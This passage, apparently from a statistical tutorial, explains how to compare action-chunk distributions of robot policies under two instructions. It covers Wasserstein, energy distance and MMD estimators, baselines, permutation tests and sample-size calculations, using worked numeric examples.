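With $\rho_a = -0.8$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $\rho_c = -0.6$, independent noise throughout gives a variance of $\sigma^2$, and shared noise without antithetic draws gives $0.5\,\sigma^2$. Antithetic draws with separate noise for each instruction give $0.2\,\sigma^2$, and combining shared noise with antithetic draws gives $0.3\,\sigma^2$. The 1975 paper recommends pilot runs to estimate which design has the lowest variance. For a robot policy, a pilot takes a few dozen chunks per instruction, from which the experimenter can compute all the correlations.

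Antithetic draws help when averaging signed quantities, but they can increase the standard error when averaging sizes. If $\Delta\mu = 0$ in the Gaussian model, then $D(-\varepsilon) = -D(\varepsilon)$, so both tables have the same squared size. The correlation $\rho_a$ is then $+1$, the opposite draw adds no information, and the standard error is $\sqrt2$ times that of the same number of independent draws.

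## Theory: comparing whole distributions of action chunks

A distance between distributions measures the instruction effect directly, however the generator turns noise into movements. The experimenter samples a batch of $n$ chunks under each instruction, $A_1,\dots,A_n$ under $\ell$ and $B_1,\dots,B_n$ under $\ell'$, and estimates the distance from the two batches. Papers on robot policies use the Wasserstein distance, the energy distance and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). All three are zero when the two distributions are equal and positive when they differ, provided MMD uses a suitable kernel.

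In the running example, a chunk is a single number, the robot hand's final position, which is either 10 cm left of centre ($-10$) or 10 cm right ($+10$). The hand goes left 80% of the time under the original instruction and 30% of the time under the counterfactual instruction. The mean positions are $0.8\times(-10)+0.2\times10=-6$ and $0.3\times(-10)+0.7\times10=+4$, so the means differ by 10 cm.

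### The Wasserstein distance

A coupling of two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is any way of drawing a pair $(A,B)$ so that $A$ by itself follows $P$ and $B$ by itself follows $Q$. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average distance within the pairs that any coupling can achieve:

$$W_1(P,Q)=\min_{\text{couplings}}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert A-B\rVert .$$

In the example, the share of left-going hands has to fall from 80% to 30%, so half of the probability moves 20 cm and the distance is $0.5\times20=10$ cm. In one dimension, the distance also equals the area between the two cumulative distribution functions. Between $-10$ and $+10$ cm, these functions have heights 0.8 and 0.3, so the area is $(0.8-0.3)\times20=10$ cm.

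Given two batches of $n$ chunks, the experimenter matches each $A_i$ with a different $B_j$ so that the average distance between matched chunks is as small as possible. For single numbers, sorting both batches and matching them by rank is enough. Whole chunks require a standard assignment algorithm, which takes the $n^2$ pairwise distances as input and runs quickly for a few hundred chunks.

The mean difference and the Wasserstein distance agree in this example only because all the probability moves in the same direction. Suppose instead that the hand goes 10 cm left or 10 cm right equally often under one instruction and always stops at 0 under the other. Both means are 0, so their difference is 0, but the Wasserstein distance is still 10 cm because all the probability has to move that far.

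The equal results also show a limitation, since 10 cm can mean either that half of the hands end up 20 cm away or that all of them end up 10 cm away. Rare outcomes also contribute little, so an instruction that sends an extra 2% of hands to the wrong side adds only 0.4 cm, even if a glass is standing there. In *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separately measured whether a limited number of draws from a policy would reach every kind of movement the demonstrator makes, because the Wasserstein distance does not capture this.

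### Energy distance and maximum mean discrepancy

The energy distance needs no matching. It compares the average distance between the batches with the average distances inside them:

$$\mathcal{E}(P,Q)=2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert A-B\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert A-A'\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert B-B'\rVert ,$$

where $A'$ and $B'$ are further independent draws from $P$ and $Q$. Two hands are 20 cm apart if they go to different sides and 0 cm apart otherwise, so each average is 20 times the probability of different sides:

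$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}|A-B| &= 20\,(0.8\times0.7+0.2\times0.3)=12.4,\\
\mathbb{E}|A-A'| &= 20\,(2\times0.8\times0.2)=6.4,\\
\mathbb{E}|B-B'| &= 20\,(2\times0.3\times0.7)=8.4.
\end{aligned}$$

The energy distance is $24.8-6.4-8.4=10$ cm. For the even split against the hand that always stops at 0, it is $2\times10-10-0=10$ cm.

The energy distance equals the Wasserstein distance here only because of the chosen numbers. If the left-going share changes by $\Delta p$, the Wasserstein distance is $20\,\Delta p$ and the energy distance is $40\,(\Delta p)^2$. These are equal at $\Delta p=0.5$, but a change from 80% to 70% gives a Wasserstein distance of 2 cm and an energy distance of 0.4 cm. Some authors call the square root of $\mathcal{E}$ the energy distance, so a reported value should be given with its formula.

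To estimate $\mathcal{E}$, the experimenter replaces each expectation with an average over pairs of chunks:

$$\widehat{\mathcal{E}}=\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\lVert A_i-B_j\rVert-\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\lVert A_i-A_j\rVert-\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\lVert B_i-B_j\rVert .$$

This version leaves out the distance from each chunk to itself. Stone (2026) uses it in *PTED*, a software package for comparing samples, because it is unbiased, and accepts that it can be negative. Including the self-distances, which are all zero, means dividing by $n^2$ instead of $n(n-1)$. On average, this makes the within-batch averages too small and the estimate too large. For example, if ten hands under the original instruction split 8 to 2 and ten under the counterfactual split 3 to 7, the estimate is 10 cm with self-distances and 8.4 cm without them. Over many such batches, the estimate averages 11.5 cm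 with self-distances and 10 cm without them.

MMD has the same structure, but with similarities instead of distances. A kernel $k(a,b)$ assigns a similarity to two chunks. The usual choice in robotics is the Gaussian kernel, also called the radial basis function kernel, which is 1 for identical chunks and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

$$k(a,b)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert a-b\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad
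\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(A,A')+\mathbb{E}\,k(B,B')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(A,B).$$

The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how far apart two chunks can be and still count as similar. As *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) explains, the method depends on a characteristic kernel, one that gives every distribution its own average in the kernel's feature space. Gaussian kernels meet this condition, so MMD computed with them is zero only when the two distributions are equal. If $k(a,b)=-\lVert a-b\rVert$, the formula for $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ gives the energy distance.

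With a bandwidth of $\sigma=10$ cm for the hand, the similarity of opposite sides is $e^{-2}\approx0.135$. The formula simplifies to $2(\Delta p)^2(1-0.135)$, which is 0.43 for the change from 80% to 30%. MMD with a Gaussian kernel has no unit and its square cannot exceed 2, so it does not directly show how far the hand moves. The table adds a very wide kernel, with a bandwidth of 200 cm.

| Comparison | Mean difference | Wasserstein-1 | Energy distance | $\mathrm{MMD}^2$, $\sigma=10$ cm | $\mathrm{MMD}^2$, $\sigma=200$ cm |
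|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% left against 30% left | 10 cm | 10 cm | 10 cm | 0.43 | 0.0025 |
| 80% left against 70% left | 2 cm | 2 cm | 0.4 cm | 0.017 | 0.0001 |
| Even split against always 0 | 0 cm | 10 cm | 10 cm | 0.35 | 0.000005 |

The biased estimator of $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ averages over all $n^2$ pairs within each batch, including each chunk's similarity of 1 to itself. The unbiased estimator drops those $n$ terms from each batch and divides by $n(n-1)$. For a kernel that depends only on the difference between two chunks, *FastMMD* (2014) gives the exact relation, which for equal batches is

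$$\mathrm{MMD}^2_u=\mathrm{MMD}^2_b+\frac{S_A+S_B-2k_0}{n-1}.$$

$S_A$ and $S_B$ are the average similarities within each batch, including self-pairs, and $k_0$ is the similarity of a chunk to itself. When both batches of ten come from the same 80/20 policy and $\sigma=10$ cm, the biased estimator averages 0.055, while the unbiased one averages 0 and is often negative.

### Shared noise is one of many couplings

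Shared-noise pairing leaves the distribution of chunks under each instruction unchanged, so it is a coupling. The Wasserstein distance is the minimum over all couplings, so

$$W_1\le\mathbb{E}\,\lVert D(\varepsilon)\rVert .$$

Drawing the noise independently for each instruction is also a coupling, and it gives an average distance of 12.4 cm in the example. A generator that reversed the order of the noise values under one instruction would give an average of 18 cm, because only 10% of draws would reach the same side under both instructions, all of them on the left.

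In one dimension, an exact flow attains the minimum because it matches draws by rank, which is the best matching there. Its paths cannot cross, so a larger noise value never ends further left than a smaller one, and matching by noise value is the same as matching by rank. Under the original instruction, every noise value below 0.84 ends on the left, and under the counterfactual, every value below $-0.52$ does. The 50% of draws between these thresholds switch from left to right, a move of 20 cm, and the others do not move, so the average move is 10 cm.

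A real sampler takes a few Euler steps instead of following the flow exactly, but this need not break the equality. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Ground Your Steps*, derive how the ideal velocity changes with the partly denoised chunk. In one dimension and with $K$ equal steps, their formula implies that a small change in $x_t$ changes the next value by the factor

$$1-\frac{1}{Kt}+\frac{(1-t)\operatorname{Var}(A\mid x_t)}{K\,t^3}.$$

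The network is never called at a $t$ below $1/K$, so the factor is never negative and the steps preserve the order of the noise values. But a trained network only approximates the ideal velocity, and it can break the order where its errors change steeply with the input.

In several dimensions the noise and the best coupling can part company even for Gaussian policies. The comparison is simplest for the Wasserstein-2 distance, which uses the root-mean-square distance within pairs instead of the average distance. In the model of Lee and colleagues, where $A=\mu+\Sigma^{1/2}\varepsilon$, the two quantities are

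$$\begin{aligned}
W_2^2&=\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\left(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right),\\
\mathbb{E}\lVert D(\varepsilon)\rVert^2&=\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\,\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_2^{1/2}\right).
\end{aligned}$$

The shared-noise and Wasserstein values agree when the covariance matrices have the same principal directions, for example when the matrices are equal or one is a multiple of the other. Otherwise the shared-noise value is larger. In the earlier example of a chunk with two time steps, the paired differences had a total variance of 32, while the trace in the Wasserstein formula is 18.8. If the means are equal, the distances are the square roots of these numbers, 5.7 and 4.3.

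The average size of the differences between shared-noise pairs is thus an upper bound on the instruction effect, and an experimenter who has already generated the pairs can compute it without solving an assignment problem. If this average is small, the instruction effect must also be small. A large average may reflect a large effect, or the generator may use its noise differently under the two texts.

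### Scales, summaries and horizons

All of these distances start from $\lVert A-B\rVert$, so they depend on which quantities the experimenter includes in the chunk and in which units. For example, a chunk might hold hand position in metres, wrist angle in radians and gripper opening from 0 to 1. A 10 cm shift of the hand then contributes 0.1, a turn of about six degrees also contributes 0.1, and closing the gripper contributes 1. If the position is in millimetres instead, the same shift contributes 100 and the other two changes hardly affect the distance. Stone notes that such rescaling changes the energy distance and that the common remedy is to standardise the data.

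Dividing each command by its standard deviation removes the units. But a joint that stays almost still throughout the data has a tiny standard deviation, so after the division its jitter counts as much as a full reach of another joint. Setting a lower limit on the divisor prevents this. Rotations need separate treatment because $179^\circ$ and $-179^\circ$ differ by two degrees, not 358, and a quaternion and its negative describe the same orientation. Measuring the distance between two orientations as the angle of the rotation from one to the other avoids both problems.

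We can compare whole chunks or summaries of them. Flattening a whole chunk turns its table of $H$ by $d$ commands into one long vector, which has 700 numbers for 50 steps of 14 commands. This keeps all the information, but a change in a few entries can be hard to detect among the rest. If all entries are independent with variance 1, two chunks from the same distribution have an expected squared distance of 1400. If the mean of a single entry differs by two standard deviations between the batches, the expected squared distance between a chunk from one batch and a chunk from the other is 1404. Measured on that entry alone, the same shift raises the expected squared distance from 2 to 6.

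A summary such as the final hand position or the object approached focuses the comparison on a few numbers that the instruction ought to affect, but the distance then does not measure differences that the summary leaves out. If two instructions lead to the same final position by different routes, the distance between final positions is zero. Choosing the summary after looking at the two batches would also invalidate a later significance test, because almost any two batches differ in some feature.

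Flattened chunks are also sensitive to timing. If two reaches are identical except that one starts three steps later, their chunks differ in nearly every row. The delay matters if the robot has to catch something on a conveyor belt, but an experimenter who wants to know which object the arm approaches might prefer a summary that ignores it.

Many policies predict more steps than the robot executes. If two instructions give the same first 20 rows and differ only later, a robot that executes 20 rows and then generates a new chunk never executes the rows that differ. A distance over all the rows compares the predicted plans, while a distance over only the executed rows compares the robot's movements before it generates the next chunk. The choice can change the distance substantially. If the positions under two instructions separate at a constant speed, their root-mean-square distance over 50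 rows is 4.7 times that over the first 10.

For MMD the experimenter also has to choose the bandwidth. When $\sigma$ is much larger than the movements, as in the last column of the table, MMD responds almost only to the difference between the means. In the first row, $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is close to $10^2/200^2=0.0025$. Comparing the even split with always 0, which has the same mean, gives a value about 500 times smaller. When $\sigma$ is very small, MMD barely separates small differences from large ones. With $\sigma=0.1$ cm, a hand that always stops at $-10$ is as far in MMD from one that always stops at $-9$ as from one that always stops on the far side of the table.

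The median heuristic is a convention that sets $\sigma$ to the median distance between pairs of samples, which can be too small for policies with several modes. Under the 80/20 policy, both samples go to the same side in 68% of pairs, so the median reflects the jitter within one side, perhaps a few millimetres, rather than the 20 cm between the sides. MMD still detects the changed proportions, but it treats every small shift of a side as a complete change. Reporting results for several bandwidths shows whether a conclusion depends on the choice of $\sigma$.

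### How robot-policy papers have chosen

Recent papers have made these choices in quite different ways, and mostly in order to compare a policy with demonstrations.

Chew Chia and colleagues used the Wasserstein-1 distance on a simulated task in which an arm with a suction gripper unloads boxes from a truck. Each chunk has 32 steps, each with four joint positions and a suction command. They divided each command by the demonstrator's standard deviation and took the root-mean-square difference over all steps and commands as the distance between two chunks. Their demonstrator was a motion planner they could query repeatedly from the same state, so they could compare 100 policy chunks with 100 demonstrator chunks at each of 507 states. This is close to the setup needed to compare two instructions, since both distributions come from the same observation and have large samples.

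Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026) used MMD in *ActSafeGuard*, which presents a method for keeping a policy's commands within safe limits. They flattened each chunk, which had 14 commands per step including the grippers, and compared 512 predicted chunks with 512 from the training data for each method and task. They used the biased estimator with a Gaussian kernel and took the median bandwidth from the demonstrations only, so that it would be the same for every method. Their $\pi_{0.5}$ policy predicted 50 steps and executed 20 before planning again, but the MMD covered all 50.

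In their main comparison of methods, the values for $\pi_{0.5}$ lie between 0.001 and 0.014, and their formula takes the square root of $\mathrm{MMD}^2$. Under this bandwidth rule, two independent batches of 512 from the same distribution would give a root of roughly 0.03 or more, from the terms comparing each chunk with itself alone. The reported values may be lower because the tables hold squared values, or because each predicted chunk has a corresponding demonstrated chunk, so the two sets vary together. In either case, these values are not a suitable reference for independent batches drawn at one observation.

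Yang and colleagues used the energy distance to decide when a flow-matching policy should evaluate its network. They left out the gripper values and replaced each of the 12 arm-joint positions with a weighted combination of that position and the nine before it. The weights depend on a single number, the order. Order 0 keeps the positions themselves, order 1 gives their changes from step to step, and order 2 gives the changes of those changes. They calibrated the order by searching from $-1$, which sums the positions, to 2, including fractional values. They had only one demonstrated chunk per observation, too few to estimate a distribution, so they compared the differences between generated and demonstrated chunks with the differences between two generated chunks. Under their assumptions, these two sets of differences have the same distribution exactly when the transformed generated and demonstrated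 chunks do.

The choice of representation also affected their results. When they searched for evaluation times using the combination calibrated for each task, the chosen times raised the average success rate on 50 simulated tasks. When they repeated the search with raw positions or plain step-to-step changes, success rates were 2.8 to 5.6 percentage points lower for $\pi_{0.5}$ and 3.7 to 12.2 points lower for GR00T N1.7.

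Other papers detect failures while the robot is running by comparing a policy's action distributions at two moments. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) measures how far the distribution of planned actions has changed since the previous chunk, assuming that a reliable policy keeps to its plan. MMD and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is computed from estimated probability densities, performed about equally well. A score based on the closest individual actions raised more false alarms, because a policy with several modes may have sampled a different one. *EVE* (2025) applies squared MMD to the time steps that both chunks cover, flattened into a vector, and reports that the scores separate failed from successful runs.

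None of the experiments in these papers changes the instruction. They show that the distances are practical for chunks of this size and can be informative about behaviour, but the values they report do not apply to instruction effects. Even with the same distance, policy and task, two papers could report very different numbers if only one included the gripper or divided by standard deviations.

### The distance when nothing has changed

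Suppose the experimenter samples both batches under the original instruction, with ten chunks in each, so the true distance is zero. If the hand goes left in eight chunks of one batch and seven of the other, the estimated Wasserstein distance is $20\times0.1=2$ cm. Swapping the two counts also gives 2 cm, because a distance is never negative, so chance differences between batches don't cancel on average. Over all possible batches from the 80/20 policy, the mean estimate is 2.8 cm. The estimate is zero 22% of the time and 6 cm or more 16% of the time.

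Whole chunks make this worse because two chunks are almost never identical, even if they describe the same reach. The estimated Wasserstein distance between finite batches is therefore almost always positive. The energy distance and MMD can be corrected by leaving out a few terms, but the Wasserstein distance has no such simple correction.

The same-instruction baseline measures how large this chance distance is. The experimenter samples another batch under the original instruction, with new noise, and measures its distance from the first. Reusing the first batch's noise would reproduce its chunks and give a baseline of zero. The batch sizes must match those in the main comparison, because larger batches have smaller chance distances. A baseline for the counterfactual is also worth measuring. In the example, its average is higher, at 3.2 cm, because a 30/70 split varies more than an 80/20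 split.

Chew Chia and colleagues measured such a baseline by querying the demonstrator 200 times at each state and dividing the results into two sets of 100. The distance between the sets shows what a policy identical to the demonstrator would have scored with 100 draws. Hocke, Gerken and colleagues (2026), in *Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior*, used a comparable check for whole trials in which a robotic fish leads another fish to a series of goals, comparing distributions of the number of goals reached. The Wasserstein distance was at most 1.22 goals when the simulated fish followed the model used in training, and between 7.90 and 47.54 goals when it followed a different model.

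Subtracting the baseline from the measured distance usually doesn't give a better estimate. In the hand example, with ten chunks per instruction, the estimated distance averages almost exactly the true 10 cm. The hand goes left so much more often under the original instruction that random sampling rarely reverses the sign of the difference, so overestimates and underestimates cancel on average. Subtracting the 2.8 cm baseline would leave 7.2 cm. It is better to report the baseline beside the measured distance, as a range of values that sampling alone can produce.

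### Permutation tests

A permutation test turns this comparison into a p-value, the probability of a result at least as large if the instruction made no difference to the distribution. The experimenter pools all $2n$ chunks, deals them at random into two new batches of $n$, and computes the distance between the new batches. After $N$ such shuffles the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffled distances at least as large as the observed one}}{N+1}.$$

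The added 1 counts the original labelling as one of the possible labellings. Without it, the p-value could be zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 0.001.

If both distributions are equal and all chunks are independent, the pooled chunks are exchangeable, meaning that every assignment of labels to them is equally likely. The observed distance is then no more likely than any shuffled one to be among the largest 5%. As Stone explains, this makes the test exact for any distribution and sample size, so at the 5% level it produces a false alarm no more than 5% of the time. The upward bias of the Wasserstein distance doesn't affect this guarantee, because the shuffled distances have the same bias.

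In the example, suppose the ten original hands split 8 to 2 and the ten counterfactual hands 3 to 7, as close as possible to the true probabilities. The estimated distance is 10 cm. There are 184,756 ways to divide the 20 hands into two batches of ten, and 12,892 of them give a distance of 10 cm or more, so the p-value is 0.07. A correct estimate of a large effect therefore fails the usual 5% threshold at this sample size.

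The result looks more striking against the same-instruction baseline, since two batches from the original policy differ by 10 cm or more only about 1% of the time. Part of the discrepancy arises because the pooled batch has 11 hands on the left and 9 on the right, and an almost even split varies more from batch to batch than an 80/20 split does.

Any distance can serve as the statistic. In the two-position example with equal batches, all three distances give the same p-value because they all increase with the difference between the two shares. In a real chunk, they can rank the shuffles differently. But the biased and unbiased versions of MMD always give the same p-value when the batches are equal in size. Shuffling leaves the total similarity of the pooled chunks unchanged, so both versions increase with the similarity within the batches. *Signature Maximum Mean Discrepancy Two-Sample Statistical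 Tests* (2025) found that the biased version sometimes performed better in tests on paths, but this cannot happen in a permutation test with equal batches.

Shuffling takes little computation for MMD and the energy distance. Stone computes the table of pairwise distances once and reuses it for every shuffle. The Wasserstein distance can reuse the table too, but each shuffle requires solving a new assignment problem.

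The experimenter has to treat every shuffled data set exactly like the unshuffled one. Scales and bandwidths computed from the pooled chunks don't need recomputing, because shuffling doesn't change the pool. A bandwidth computed only from the chunks under the original instruction depends on the labels, so the program must recompute it after each shuffle.

With several observations, the chunks are exchangeable only within each observation, so the experimenter computes one distance per observation, averages the distances, and shuffles labels separately within each observation. Pooling the chunks from all observations can hide an effect completely. If the new instruction changes every hand position from left to right for one observation and from right to left for another, the distance is 20 cm for each observation, but both pooled distributions are split evenly between left and right. Yang and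 colleagues avoided this problem by attaching a summary of the observation to every sample before computing the energy distance.

### Why shared noise needs a different test

Ordinary shuffling requires independent noise for each chunk. If the $i$th chunks in the two batches use the same noise draw, they are dependent. The original labelling always puts them in different batches, but a random shuffle often puts them in the same one, so the labellings are not equally likely even if the instruction has no effect on the distribution.

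When the pairs are positively related, the test misses real effects. Suppose the hand's position has a standard deviation of 2 cm and the counterfactual instruction moves it 0.1 cm to the right on every draw. The two batches then differ by exactly 0.1 cm. Shuffled batches of ten differ by about 0.7 cm or more on average, because they contain different draws. The observed distance is smaller than almost all the shuffled distances, so the p-value is close to 1, even though the effect is present in every pair.

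Negatively related pairs cause too many false alarms. In the earlier example of a generator that returns $\varepsilon$ under one instruction and $-\varepsilon$ under the other, the two distributions are equal. But for each command, the difference between the batch means has a standard deviation of $2/\sqrt n$, while the differences produced by shuffling have a standard deviation of approximately $\sqrt2/\sqrt n$. A test of that difference at the 5% level would therefore give a false alarm about 17% of the time.

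A paired permutation test randomly swaps the two labels within each pair, and each swap reverses the sign of that pair's difference. The test compares the observed statistic, such as the size of the mean paired difference, with its values after many rounds of random swaps. It is exact if $(A,B)$ and $(B,A)$ have the same joint distribution. This condition implies that $A$ and $B$ have the same distribution, but $A$ and $B$ can have the same distribution without meeting it, so the test can reject the condition even when the instruction has no effect.

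For example, suppose a hand has three possible positions, $-10$, 0 and $+10$ cm. Two noise entries form a vector whose direction selects the position, with each third of the circle leading to a different one. The counterfactual instruction rotates this assignment by a third of a circle, so draws that led to $-10$ now lead to 0, those that led to 0 lead to $+10$, and those that led to $+10$ lead to $-10$. The distributions are equal, because both instructions send the hand to each position one third of the time. Yet for the same draw, the hand's position shifts 10 cm to the right in two thirds of cases and 20 cm to the left in the other third.

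If the statistic is the number of draws that move right, the swap test's null hypothesis implies an even split on average. With 60 draws, typically 40 would move right and 20 left, for a p-value of about 0.01. This result correctly shows that the new text changes where each draw leads, but it would be wrong to treat it as evidence of an instruction effect. The mean paired difference is zero here, and with many draws a swap test based on it gives false positives at about the intended rate. The mean is therefore the safer statistic for shared-noise pairs, and a clear rejection using it supports a difference between the mean chunks.

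The experimenter can still use stored pairs to compare the whole distributions. From 100 shared-noise pairs, the experimenter can take the original chunks of the first 50 draws and the counterfactual chunks of the last 50. No draw then appears in both batches, so ordinary shuffling is valid again, but the test uses only half of the chunks.

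## Theory: how many samples separate an instruction effect from noise

Ten chunks per instruction were too few to reliably detect the difference between a hand that goes left 80% of the time under one instruction and 30% under the other. Two batches that matched these probabilities exactly gave a p-value of 0.07. In repeated experiments, the permutation test would reach the 5% threshold about 43% of the time with ten chunks per instruction and about 85% of the time with twenty.

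These percentages are the test's power, the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. The significance level, usually 5%, is the probability the experimenter accepts of a false alarm when there is no effect. In *Beyond Binary Success*, a paper on comparing robot policies, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) call a false alarm a false discovery and a failure to detect a real effect a missed discovery. They set a limit on false discoveries, then look for the procedure that best balances missed discoveries against the number of trials.

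### A shift in the mean

The simplest case is one number read from the chunk, such as the sideways position of the hand in the last row. Suppose its standard deviation is $\sigma$ under both instructions and the new instruction shifts its mean by $\delta$. The effect size is $\delta/\sigma$, the shift in units of noise.

With $n$ independent chunks per instruction, the difference between the two batch means has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects when this difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A normally distributed estimate exceeds the threshold 80% of the time if its mean lies 0.84 standard errors above it. The shift must therefore equal 2.80 standard errors, which gives

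$$n = 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 \approx 2\times 7.85\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 .$$

For a shift of $0.3\sigma$, the formula gives 175 chunks per instruction. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), a guide for psychologists, gives 176 for the same effect size. The extra sample comes from estimating $\sigma$ from the data, which requires Student's $t$ distribution instead of the normal.

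Sharing the noise multiplies $n$ by $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two numbers in a pair. The table gives the number of chunks needed per instruction for 80% power at the 5% significance level, with the $t$-corrected count in brackets.

| Shift | Independent noise ($\rho=0$) | Pairs, $\rho=0.5$ | Pairs, $\rho=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\delta=0.5\sigma$ | 63 (64) | 32 (34) | 7 (9) |
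| $\delta=0.2\sigma$ | 393 (394) | 197 (199) | 40 (42) |

These correlations are assumed values chosen to show the range. The real $\rho$ depends on the policy, the observation, the pair of instructions and the command, and it can be negative. At $\rho=-0.5$, detecting a shift of $0.5\sigma$ would take 95 pairs.

When the standard deviations differ or the distribution has several peaks, the experimenter can calculate the sample size from the variance of the difference, $n = 7.85\operatorname{Var}(X-Y)/\delta^2$. In the Gaussian example with a shift of 0.6 cm and standard deviations of 2 and 2.5 cm, the formula gives 224 independent chunks per instruction or 6 pairs. For the policy that reaches for either the cup or the bowl, it gives 17 independent chunks per instruction or 12 pairs. All four counts are approximate, especially the small ones.

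### Why whole chunks need more

The formula covers a shift in one known number. An experimenter who compares whole chunks with the Wasserstein distance has a harder estimation problem. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, bound the average distance between a distribution $P$ and a batch $P_n$ of $n$ samples from it. If the distribution has light enough tails, their theorem gives

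$$\mathbb{E}\,W_1(P_n,P)\ \le\ C\times
\begin{cases}
n^{-1/2} & d=1,\\
n^{-1/2}\log(1+n) & d=2,\\
n^{-1/d} & d\ge 3,
\end{cases}$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates and $C$ does not depend on $n$. For two batches from the same distribution, the average distance is at most twice as large, as *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) notes.

A chunk of 50 steps with 7 commands each has 350 coordinates. At the rate $n^{-1/350}$, collecting 100 times as many chunks would reduce the chance distance by 1.3%, and halving it would take $2^{350}$ times as many, which is more than $10^{105}$. The textbook *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) calls this the curse of dimensionality and contrasts it with ordinary averages, whose mean squared error falls as $1/n$ in any dimension.

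Fournier and Guillin show that the rate can be this slow for a uniform distribution on a cube. If the cube is divided into about $n$ cells with sides proportional to $n^{-1/d}$, the probability that $n$ samples leave half of the cells empty stays above a fixed positive value. Much of the probability in each empty cell must then move a distance comparable to the cell's width, and in high dimension the cells stay wide even when there are many of them.

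Successive rows of a chunk are similar and the joints move together, so robot movements do not fill the 350-dimensional cube. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, prove that the convergence rate depends on the intrinsic dimension of the distribution, which can be far below the number of coordinates. If the chunks for one observation varied along only five directions, halving the chance distance would take $2^5=32$ times as many chunks. The number of coordinates does not determine the intrinsic dimension, so the experimenter has to measure how fast the same-instruction baseline falls as the batch size grows.

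Fournier and Guillin show that when a distribution is concentrated on two points, the distance falls as $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension, because only the proportions vary from batch to batch. For the hand that goes left 80% of the time, the baseline therefore falls from 2.8 cm with ten chunks per batch to about 0.9 cm with a hundred. If the movements within each mode also jitter by a few millimetres, the jitter's contribution to the baseline falls at the slow high-dimensional rate, but it is only on the order of a few millimetres.

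MMD avoids the slow rate. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, quote a bound from the researchers who introduced the MMD test: for a kernel with values up to $K$ and batches of $n$, with probability at least $1-\eta$,

$$\left|\mathrm{MMD}_b^2-\mathrm{MMD}^2\right|\ \le\ 4\sqrt{\frac{K}{n}}\left(1+\log\frac{2}{\eta}\right).$$

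The dimension does not appear in the bound. *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation* (Cribeiro-Ramallo, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions on the kernel, no estimator of MMD has a better worst-case rate than $n^{-1/2}$. But the bound is useless for choosing a sample size. For a Gaussian kernel, 100 chunks per instruction and $\eta=0.05$, it allows an error of 1.88 in a quantity that cannot exceed 2.

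Nor does a small estimation error imply a powerful test, because the quantity to be detected also shrinks. For two Gaussian distributions with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate and a kernel bandwidth near the median distance, Reddi and colleagues derive

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\approx\frac{\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2}{\sigma^2(d+2)\,e}.$$

A shift of $2\sigma$ in a single coordinate gives about 0.12 when $d=10$ and 0.004 when $d=350$. In their simulations of such shifts, power fell as the dimension increased at every bandwidth they tried.

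The required sample size is easy to calculate for a simpler statistic, the squared distance between the two batch means, if all entries are independent with a known standard deviation $\sigma$. Detecting a shift of $0.5\sigma$ in one entry takes 63 chunks per instruction when the experimenter tests that entry alone, 88 when testing three entries together, and about 570 when testing all 350, because the other 349 entries contribute only noise.

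The result reverses if the instruction shifts every entry by $0.5\sigma$. The total shift is then $9.4\sigma$, and in theory two chunks per instruction suffice. (A permutation test needs at least four, because with three per batch, the original labelling and the one with the batches swapped make up 10% of the 20 possible labellings.) Reddi and colleagues use the same contrast to explain why earlier simulations disagreed about MMD in high dimension. Some simulations had shifted only one coordinate, while others had shifted all of them, which makes the problem easier as coordinates are added. Whether a whole-chunk test is wasteful therefore depends on how widely the instruction's effect spreads over the chunk.

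Test power also depends on the kernel bandwidth. The median heuristic gave the highest power in their Gaussian example, but much wider kernels did better with Laplace distributions and a Laplace kernel. *Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes a more general limit. Against some natural classes of differences, an MMD test whose kernel stays fixed as the sample grows is not minimax optimal, meaning that other tests can detect smaller worst-case differences from the same number of samples. The paper compares two modifications of MMD that remove this disadvantage.

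### Reducing the dimension

The most effective remedy is to test fewer numbers and choose them before looking at the comparison. If the instruction names a different object, the hand's position at the last executed row is a natural choice because it has only three coordinates. Testing only this position misses differences elsewhere in the chunk, such as a gripper that closes too early.

An experimenter who does not know which direction to test can use some of the action chunks to compute the direction in which the two means differ most relative to the noise. Projecting fresh chunks onto that direction then gives a valid one-dimensional test.

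Sliced distances avoid the slow convergence but still dilute the effect. The program projects all chunks onto a random direction, computes the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance by sorting, and averages over a few hundred directions. Each of these distances converges at the fast $n^{-1/2}$ rate, and so does their average. But a random direction in 350 dimensions picks up on average only 4% of a shift in a single coordinate, while the noise along that direction is not reduced.

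### More draws or more scenes

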